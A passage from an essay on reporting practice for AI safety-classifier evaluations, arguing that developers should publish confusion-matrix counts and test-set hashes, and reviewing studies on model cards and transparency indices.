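The risk that test prompts will leak into training data is a good reason to keep them private, but developers can still publish a confusion matrix, which contains no prompts. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a NIST programme, started in 2026, that tests models on data their developers have not seen, beginning with models that handle images and text. A similar programme for safety classifiers could publish the confusion matrix counts and keep the test items secret. Developers with a private test set can also publish a cryptographic hash of the file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters an item. They could later use it to prove to an auditor that they tested two versions on the same set.

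**Secret or illegal material.** Developers can publish counts without releasing the material itself, just as medical researchers publish cross-tabulations of confidential patient records. Anthropic had good reasons not to publish its nuclear prompts, but it could have published the numbers of harmful and acceptable ones without revealing how to build a weapon.

One objection is cost, since a small team may be unable to label thousands of items. It can still publish the four counts for the items it has, because it needed them to calculate recall and precision. Resources don't seem to be the main obstacle. Addagada wrote the detailed evaluation of Semalith alone, while OpenAI and Meta left out even the size of their test sets.

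**False certainty.** Readers may well assume that a confidence interval covers all possible error, although it doesn't account for wrong labels or unrepresentative items. This objection is serious, but a bare "90%" encourages even more confidence. Developers can reduce the problem by stating next to the interval what it covers. Keller and colleagues similarly want evaluators to disclose the assumptions behind their statistics, and STARD has a separate item for bias and generalisability.

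Meta leaves competitors out of the Llama Guard 4 card because they typically follow different safety policies, which in its view makes direct comparison impossible. The objection has some merit because a classifier that passes a request for medical advice has made an error under Meta's policy but might be correct under another company's. The objection doesn't apply to comparisons between versions under one policy, or to publishing the counts for a single model.

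This objection is also weaker for Llama Guard than it first appears. According to NVIDIA's copy of the card, Meta based its categories on a taxonomy from MLCommons, an industry consortium, and added one for code interpreter abuse. Other developers could label a shared set under the MLCommons definitions and compare their models in the categories they all cover. A company with its own policy would still need to run its own test, but could use the shared results to choose which models to try.

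### What makes developers report more?

Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, tested whether prompts help people document models. Their tool, DocML, shows the sections of a model card beside the programmer's code, explains each one and warns about empty sections before export. Sixteen people who had shared models before, half of them using the tool, each spent about 40 minutes choosing a model, building another and updating a flawed model card.

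Three of the eight people with DocML wrote about ethical considerations, compared with none of the others. This is weak evidence because the groups were so small (p = 0.2 by Fisher's exact test), and a technical fault kept one of the three from using the tool until near the end. The tool didn't help people find mistakes. Bhat and colleagues had planted three inconsistencies in each card, and the group with DocML corrected 9 out of 24, while the other group corrected 10.

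The people without the tool mostly added details about evaluation, so programmers may need less encouragement to write about performance than about ethics, though they might still not report the right figures. A template with empty cells for the four counts might help, as DocML's headings seemed to, but the study didn't test this.

Calling documentation a model card seems to do little to improve it. Bhat and colleagues found that documentation on Hugging Face, which calls every model's description a model card, was on average no more informative than GitHub documentation that never mentioned model cards. Google's Model Card Toolkit, which can fill in evaluation results automatically, had hardly any users on GitHub.

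Developers may have a commercial reason to write better cards. In an experiment for their survey *What's documented in AI?* (2024), Liang and colleagues added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had poor ones or none. Weekly downloads tended to rise afterwards, though the association was only moderate. Because the researchers wrote the cards themselves, the experiment doesn't show that the prospect of more downloads would persuade developers to write them.

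Public commitments may help too, but the evidence is mixed. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), companies that had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI scored above average, but companies that were already open may have been more willing to sign. The average score for all companies fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though the two averages aren't strictly comparable because the index added new indicators and companies.

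Requiring a completed checklist for publication is probably the most promising way to improve reporting. Singh cites research in which reporting improved more at journals that required one with each submission than at journals that only endorsed a guideline. When Bhat and colleagues studied Hugging Face, the site didn't check the content of a card before publishing a model. For safety classifiers, it could ask for the four counts and the threshold at upload, and display "not reported" where a developer leaves them out.
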